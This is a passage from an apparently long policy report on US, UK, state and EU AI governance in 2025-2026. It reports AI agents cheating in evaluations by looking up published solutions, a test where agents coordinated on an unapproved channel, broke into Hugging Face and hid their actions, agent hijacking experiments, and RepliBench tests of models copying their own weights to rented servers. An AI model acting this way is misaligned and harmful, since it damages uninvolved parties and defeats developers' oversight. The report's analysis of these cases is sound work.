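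It is harder to say how much research the new agreement stopped. The list of desired skills does not itself cancel research, but it may discourage universities from proposing it. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name. It said that much of the earlier work would continue, with more attention to measurement, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

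Staff losses probably mattered less than the February 2025 headlines suggested, since NIST at first dismissed far fewer people than it had planned. Axios could not tell whether officials were targeting the institute because of its subject or because new employees are the easiest to fire.

CAISI's June 2025 remit set a standard of "demonstrable risks" and did not name loss of control. That standard suits hacking, which a test can quickly demonstrate, better than aims that a model might hide from its testers. But CAISI also had to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and a method that finds backdoors planted by a foreign developer might also find aims that a model acquired unintentionally.

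### American work under other names

Research on AI agents continued through the change of government. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, US AISI published an experiment on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 percent of the time, while a new attack developed with British help succeeded 81 percent of the time. CAISI tested DeepSeek for agent hijacking that September.

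Hijacking requires a human attacker, so it fits the security framing. CAISI has also studied a problem that does not fit this framing. In late 2025 its staff described how models had cheated in its evaluations without being told to, for example by looking up published solutions to hacking challenges on the internet. CAISI treated this mild form of misalignment as a measurement problem, because copying answers inflates a model's score. In early 2026 CAISI also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, mainly to make them secure and able to work with one another.

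The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than CAISI's remit by recommending a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to explain its behaviour. Control researchers look for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad. Both fields have been central to work on misalignment for years.

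The plan justified this research on defence grounds. It noted that even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on one where lives are at stake. The security framing thus supported misalignment research, although the plan did not use the term. The plan provided no funding, so the recommendation depended on agencies that had other priorities.

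Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security rests on similar reasoning and requires systems to be steerable and controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets it as requiring both speed and safeguards, with no trade-off between them. Armies have good reasons to want controllable systems, because a drone that its operators can't control is useless as well as dangerous.

An army wants a model that obeys its commanders, but many alignment researchers also want models to refuse seriously harmful orders. The Pentagon treated such refusals as a supply chain risk in its dispute with Anthropic. Research funded by defence agencies may therefore make models easier to control without settling who should control them, or what a model should do when its instructions are bad.

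### The British institute after its renaming

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images. Tech Policy Press compares the British change with the American one and argues that a national security framing separates countries' research agendas as well as their policies.

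The timing suggests that ministers were considering the US government's views. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. The institute also gave up the subjects that Trump's officials disliked most. But ministers did not cite US views as a reason, and they might have made the same choice to focus the institute on fewer subjects.

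UK AISI continued to research misalignment. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. It tested steps such as renting a server, obtaining the model's weights and earning money to pay for computing. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple defences, but they struggled with identity checks. *RepliBench* concluded that no model was yet a credible threat, but that all the abilities were improving fast.

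That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million and free computing time. Its partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so British taxpayers did not pay for all of it. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, from eight countries.

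The original £15 million was worth about $20 million, twice the American institute's annual budget. UK AISI as a whole receives roughly $80 million a year.

Company money is a strength but also a weakness, because a developer that helps pay for alignment research has an interest in methods that let it keep releasing models, and perhaps less interest in evidence that it should stop. Still, after the institute removed "safety" from its name, the fund paid for a kind of research that the institute's 2024 grants had not covered.

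### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were not supposed to contact one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

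This was misalignment by any ordinary definition, because the agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. It was also a temporary loss of control, since OpenAI did not know for a week what its agents had done, and a cyberattack, since they had entered Hugging Face's computers without permission.

Officials would respond differently depending on whether they saw the incident as a cyberattack or as misalignment. After a cyberattack, they ask the victim to report it, repair the flaw and warn others. After a case of misalignment, they would also want to know what in the training produced the behaviour, whether other models share it, and whether the developer should keep using the model in the meantime. The incident is therefore a good test of the critics' fear that the security framing hides misalignment from officials.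 If the critics are right, officials would have asked only for reports and repairs.

In mid-September, President Trump told a technology summit by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and called such fears a hoax. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The executives promised "four layers of controls and audits" to ensure that models act as intended, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord does not use the word "misalignment", but it addresses the problem more directly than Biden's reporting requirement did.

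### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he had ordered officials to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Two of the four leaders come from outside the security agencies. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) notes that the announcement followed attempts by agents to hack into federal databases.

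The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a period of 120 days for its recommendations and puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
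- model control and accountability

Model control is on the list because AI models caused a series of breaches that summer. The Egyptian newspaper *Shorouk News* (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*), relaying Bloomberg, attributes the Force's creation to public worry about catastrophic risks, which grew too strong for the administration to ignore after these breaches. "Model control" is a vague term that could refer to whether people can control a model or to who is responsible when they fail to.

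Officials have mostly talked about who is responsible for misalignment. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". MeriTalk quoted Clayton as saying of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Force's first case concerned Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said he had immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent it from happening again.

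Holding developers liable is a sensible way to handle misalignment without understanding what causes it. A car maker has to fix brakes that fail whether or not anyone knows why they failed. The comparison doesn't hold if nobody knows how to fix the fault, and Kupor came close to raising this problem in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He acknowledged worries about controlling more capable systems and expected safeguards to develop along with them. He also wanted the government to check companies' safety claims independently.

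The reporting system Michael is building will cover "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. An agent that hides its work from its developer without breaking into anything would have to count as one of the "other issues". The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

By 12 November the emphasis had moved further towards cyber defence. The task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News adds that officials asked agencies to limit legal liability for such incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report them. This softened the October warning, but officials can't study breakouts they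 don't know about, and AI companies had disclosed several only weeks or months later, some after independent researchers had found them.

A parallel Justice Department task force has a narrower focus. Its founding memorandum lists misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The list does not include misaligned models, which is unsurprising because prosecutors need a defendant.

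### Dropped, renamed or barely begun

| Work | State by December 2026 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" in the American research agreement | Wording dropped, much of the work continued | Partisan hostility to the word |
| Fairness in the American research agreement | Dropped | Partisan hostility |
| Bias and free speech at UK AISI | Dropped | The security framing, perhaps with an eye on Washington |
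| American tests of hijacked and cheating agents | Continued under new names | The security framing helped |
| American research on interpretability and control | Barely begun as a national programme | A small budget and no dedicated money |
| British research on alignment and loss of control | Continued and grew | Earlier plans, experienced staff and more money |
| American oversight of rogue agents | Barely begun | The incidents of summer 2026 |

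Budget cuts explain little in this table, because the American institute was poor from the beginning.

The British case is the best evidence that a security label does not by itself end misalignment work. UK AISI adopted the label before its American counterpart did, and then increased its spending on alignment. But this is only one country, and Britain had advantages that other governments may lack. The same party stayed in office, the institute already employed people who cared about misalignment, and "safety" had not become a partisan insult. A security label might do more damage in an institution without such staff, because nobody there would insist that security includes misalignment.

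Without the security framing, the US government would probably not have done more on misalignment. Trump's officials disliked the word "safety" for reasons unrelated to the framing, and US AISI had no large misalignment programme to lose. The framing may have helped a little, since the Action Plan's clause on interpretability and control relied on a defence argument.

The critics have a stronger case about what officials do once they accept that a model has misbehaved. So far the Super Intelligence Force has concentrated on reports, repairs and responsibility, which security and law enforcement officials understand well. The government could learn from a good reporting system that 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it would have to pay for the kind of research UK AISI funds to learn why the other 500 did not.

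## Race rhetoric and the retreat from federal safety rules

Race rhetoric presents AI development as a contest between states that one side must win. In 2025 and 2026, politicians and companies used it to argue against safety rules, even rules that had little to do with China. Some critics blame safety advocates for this, because advocates had described advanced AI as a technology that could decide who rules the world.

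### When caution pays

A developer or state that could make a system safer by slowing down has to weigh two risks. In a simple model, it chooses caution when:

Accident risk avoided × cost of an accident > added chance of losing × perceived cost of losing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay lowers the chance of a serious accident by 0.05, that the accident would do 100 units of harm, and that the delay raises the chance of losing the race by 0.2. The delay reduces the expected harm from an accident by 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. It is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from losing the race seems smaller than 25 units, because 0.2 × 25 is also 5.

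A company that expects to lose some customers might put the harm from losing at 10 and accept the delay. If politicians persuade it that the loser will live under a foreign dictatorship, it might put the harm at 60. The right side is then 12, so the delay would have to lower the accident risk by 0.12 to be worthwhile, even though the system is as dangerous as before.

Race rhetoric can also raise the 0.2 added chance of losing, because a pause looks riskier to someone who believes the other side will never slow down. An agreement to slow down together lowers that chance. If it fell to 0.04, caution would be worthwhile as long as the perceived harm from losing was below 125.

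The model leaves out that a careless rival's accident could harm everyone. That risk gives a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals another reason to stay ahead of them.

### Securitisation and the study of policy language

Securitisation begins with what *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) calls a "securitising move", in which someone with authority claims that a threat to survival justifies emergency measures. An audience, such as a legislature, can accept or reject the claim. Claims about abstract threats meet less resistance because people can't check them against their own experience. For example, nobody has seen a country lose a race to superintelligence, whereas a parent may know what a chatbot said to a child.

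Emergency measures usually let a government do more than the normal rules allow, but people often use race rhetoric about AI to argue that the government should leave companies alone.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. The study linked words that appeared together in a 15-word window more often than chance would predict. In the European texts, "safety" was linked most strongly with "health". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was linked most strongly with "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was associated more with "robustness" and "reliability" than with "security". Guo and Zhang conclude that governments that all endorse "AI safety" may be regulating different things.

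The American result is fragile because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, the number a single use of the word would produce. The study also did not count race language or test whether any wording changed a policy.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score policy texts on five aims, including safety and national security. They write in their introduction that the idea of a winner-takes-all race can make caution look unpatriotic. The scores measure how much a text emphasises each aim, not whether cautious people lost influence.

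The other two works argue a case. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses speeches, hearings and company submissions to describe what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that a lead gained without rules makes the country safer. He disputes the first by citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, losing one does less harm than people who use race rhetoric claim.

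Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI systems do most AI research. Past gaps can't show whether he is right, because people still did that research then. A weakness in Abiri's case against the second assumption, which he partly acknowledges, is that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, draws on the history of nuclear safety. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had earlier worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. His limit did not depend on which country was ahead. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of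 replacing democratically chosen limits with their own judgements and citing an arms race and speculative catastrophes as justification. Starr's example shows that a country can keep fixed limits during a dangerous rivalry, but it is weaker evidence about how far AI developers have lowered theirs.

### The argument in Paris and Washington

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance argued that too much regulation could destroy the AI industry just as it was getting started. He also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and cautioned allies against working with them. A listener could easily conclude that regulation helped those regimes, even without an example of a rule that did.

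Companies made the connection explicit in March 2025, in AI Action Plan submissions that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes at length. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Anthropic wanted the government to test models, and also asked it to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

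Race language does not always lead to deregulation. In his January 2025 farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also asked for safeguards. China's leaders have used competitive language for years too. Its 2023 generative AI rules dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. In both countries, officials who wanted binding duties also talked about winning. Race rhetoric seems to have helped existing opponents of safety rules more than it created new ones.

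### Attempts to override state laws

Because Congress had passed no broad law on AI, several states wrote their own. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), among others.

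| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to challenge state laws in court and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No state law overridden by the order itself |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
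| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill pairs a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with duties for large developers | Followed by a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that conflicting state laws give way to federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Under revision to let stronger state laws stand |

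By March 2026, supporters of a ban on state AI regulation had twice failed to attach one to unrelated legislation (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). David Sacks still defended the White House's new proposal by saying that state rules "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (quoted in WTOP News, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). In the proposal, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is a matter of national security and foreign policy (Reyner, *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws*, 2026). The proposal would have let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and their say over where to put data centres (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

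In securitisation theory, the moratorium was a securitising move that its audience rejected. Even a Republican-majority Senate did not accept that competition with China justified suspending the states' usual powers. The 99 votes probably overstate the opposition, since senators often join a side that has already won, but Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, played a key part in defeating the moratorium. The March proposal gave much more attention to children and electricity prices, which voters know from their own lives.

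Companies also had a reason unrelated to China to oppose state laws. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated using its own assumptions that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Emil Michael of the Pentagon also warned in November 2026 that without a clear framework "535 legislators" might write regulation that could "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

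The June draft shows what safety advocates might have gained from a trade. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included harmful actions that a model takes without meaningful human oversight. CAISI would have received $300 million over three years. But during the freeze, states could not have responded to new dangers in how developers build models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

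Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, began rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Race rhetoric therefore did not persuade Congress to override state laws. It may have done more to prevent federal laws, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. But the administration's dislike of regulation and the companies' interest in avoiding it would probably have been enough to prevent those laws without the rhetoric.

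### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards with a weaker commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

The change fits the inequality closely. Pausing adds little to a company's chance of losing if it is far ahead of its rivals, but much more if it is level with them. Anthropic also had a fair safety argument, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if equally capable but less careful ones continue. But if every developer adopts the same condition, none will pause when they are close together, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

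Competition with other American companies can explain the decision without national race rhetoric, because Anthropic's closest competitors included OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei had told Congress in July 2023 that a pause in American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", so Anthropic's leaders did not learn the race argument from the Trump administration.

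### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
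2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord's first layer covers models' "alignment" as well as their capabilities, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump described it as self-policing. On the day the accord was released, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

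An agreement among competitors can make caution easier, because a company that delays a model for an audit loses less ground if its rivals do the same. But the company needs a way to know whether they have. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient evaluator and still claim to comply. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might fix this. But these meetings carry a legal risk, because private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

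The accord was a partial return to Biden's approach. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, then added a binding reporting requirement, which Trump ended. Three years after the 2023 commitments, the government was again relying on companies' promises, although AI models had become much more capable.

### Did safety advocates feed the race?

The inequality shows how a warning about AI could backfire. Suppose a reader rates the harm from an accident at 100 and the harm from losing the race at 20. With the earlier probabilities, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so the reader favours caution. After reading a persuasive essay, the reader raises the harm from an accident to 200, but also comes to believe that the winner will gain lasting military supremacy, which raises the harm from losing to 60. The left side is now 10 and the right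 side is 12, so the reader wants to go faster despite thinking an accident would be twice as bad as before.

Aschenbrenner's essays combined these two warnings in 2024, and Amodei's testimony had done so more mildly in 2023. So people worried about AI safety did sometimes argue for speed, as critics have charged.

It is much harder to show that advocates started the race or that it would have been weaker without them. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018 included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That October, President Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. By September 2022, Sullivan had made it official American policy to seek the largest possible lead in advanced chips. None of them needed advocates to give them the idea, and Facebook was defending itself against competition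 law, which had nothing to do with AI accidents.

Some critics of the race narrative say the real race is mainly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that the US-China race began as a fiction, and that many of its prominent promoters benefit through investments or looser regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to build superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. Xi's words do not refute this, because a government can want its own advanced chips and software without believing that one system will decide the contest permanently.

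The advocates' main contribution is probably the belief that superintelligence could give the winner permanent power. Companies and officials already had reasons to talk about winning, but this belief, which owes a lot to people who feared the technology, makes losing look far worse than a loss of markets or a weaker army would. There is little public evidence that it caused officials to drop any particular safety rule, and the Republican promise to repeal Biden's order rested on complaints about innovation and left-wing ideas.

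### Security arguments for restraint

Defenders of the framing can answer that security concerns also lead governments to cooperate. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

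In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Safety advocates had pursued these aims for years, and a cabinet member in a government committed to AI dominance was now endorsing them.

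The security case for the channel is that a quick warning could prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might take it for an attack by the US government. Both governments can want the channel even if each still hopes to win the AI race.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The White House Accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government. Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

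The dialogue is weak evidence that advocates' security arguments persuaded either government. It followed a summer in which AI agents attacked real organisations, and it was part of a summit that also dealt with tariffs. Those attacks would have given both governments a reason to talk even if no one had compared AI to nuclear weapons, although that comparison made a hotline an obvious model.

It also does little so far to reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. A government that learns of an accident afterwards has no assurance that its rival will slow down before the next one. Joint testing standards could eventually provide some assurance, if each side could check that the other followed them. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He said China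 was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

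## Binding rules in US states and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed binding laws for developers of frontier AI, while the US government relied mostly on promises. None of the four has much authority over national security. The federal government handles defence and foreign policy for the American states. EU countries remain responsible for their own national security, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Comparing these laws with federal policy can therefore help show whether binding rules needed a security argument.

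### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut such a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. OpenAI opposed the bill, partly because it thought AI's importance for national security made frontier models a federal matter.

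Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He then convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

SB 53 put those recommendations into law. As Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also share their risk assessments with the state's emergency office. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. SB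 53 left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that are too risky.

### New York and Illinois

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before settling on a final version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Legislators also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which companies had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The final law still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee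 them.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The technology lobby opposed the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. The bill still passed the Illinois House unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

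### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI, from hiring to medical devices, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, provide information about them to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier.

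The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they obey the law, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

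| Law | Developers with the main duties | Start | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
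| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Outside evaluation in most cases under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

The dangers these laws address closely resemble those in the security debate. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois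 closely followed the definitions in California and New York.

The arguments for the laws were broader. The California Legislature's *SB 53* opens with findings, the first of which is about the state's lead in AI innovation. Only one finding mentions hacking and biological attacks, and it also lists loss of control. At least six concern transparency, reporting or public trust.

Pritzker, as quoted in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), said many in Washington were captive to special interests. He warned against letting a few companies escape accountability while ordinary people bore the consequences. This is an ordinary argument for regulating companies, and an official could make it about a bank or a chemical plant.

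EU laws begin with recitals, which are paragraphs explaining the reasons for the law. The AI Act's recitals mostly concern health, safety, fundamental rights and the single market. Recital 110, on systemic risk, mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and privacy. The Code of Practice lists four risks that developers are to assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

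| What is counted | Weapons and cyberattack | Loss of control | Consumer protection, rights and transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three routes to catastrophe in SB 53 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The findings of SB 53 | 1 | 1 | At least 6 |
| The four risks in the EU code | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Some items count in both of the first two columns, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight and the California finding that covers both hacking and loss of control. Manipulation could also count as a security risk if a foreign state were behind it.

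The result depends on which part of a law is counted. Weapons and cyberattacks are prominent in the definitions, while California's findings are mostly about transparency. Loss of control is about as prominent as weapons in all three rows. By contrast, the threshold in Executive Order 14409 concerns only cyber capabilities.

### Would these laws exist without the security framing?

These legislatures used ordinary powers over public safety and commerce to bind developers, and they made an emergency office, a financial regulator, an attorney general and the European Commission responsible for carrying out the rules. They did not need to present AI as a threat to the state, which is good evidence that binding rules do not require the security framing.

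It is weaker evidence that the framing had no influence on the laws, because they have much in common with Biden's 2023 executive order. The order used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also named models that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. SB 53 covers nearly the same dangers. The list of risks in Recital 110 explicitly draws on "international approaches".

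But the order may not have been the original source. Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, and both documents could have drawn on the same safety researchers. An analysis by the California Legislature also names three groups behind SB 53, and two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, campaign on AI safety. Without arguments about weapons and cyberattacks, California might still have regulated AI, but it probably would have focused more on discrimination or chatbots and less on disasters that kill 50 people.

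The difference between these places and Washington also has causes unrelated to framing. Democrats controlled the governor's office and the legislature in all three states. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and President Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI. The EU began drafting its law in 2021, before concern about chatbots became widespread.

Utah, a Republican state, shows how much party and federal pressure could matter. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without opposition. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate leader, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

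Pressure from companies also weakened rules outside Washington. New York dropped audits and most penalties from its rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had European AI companies to protect, asked for self-regulation of the most capable models instead of binding duties.

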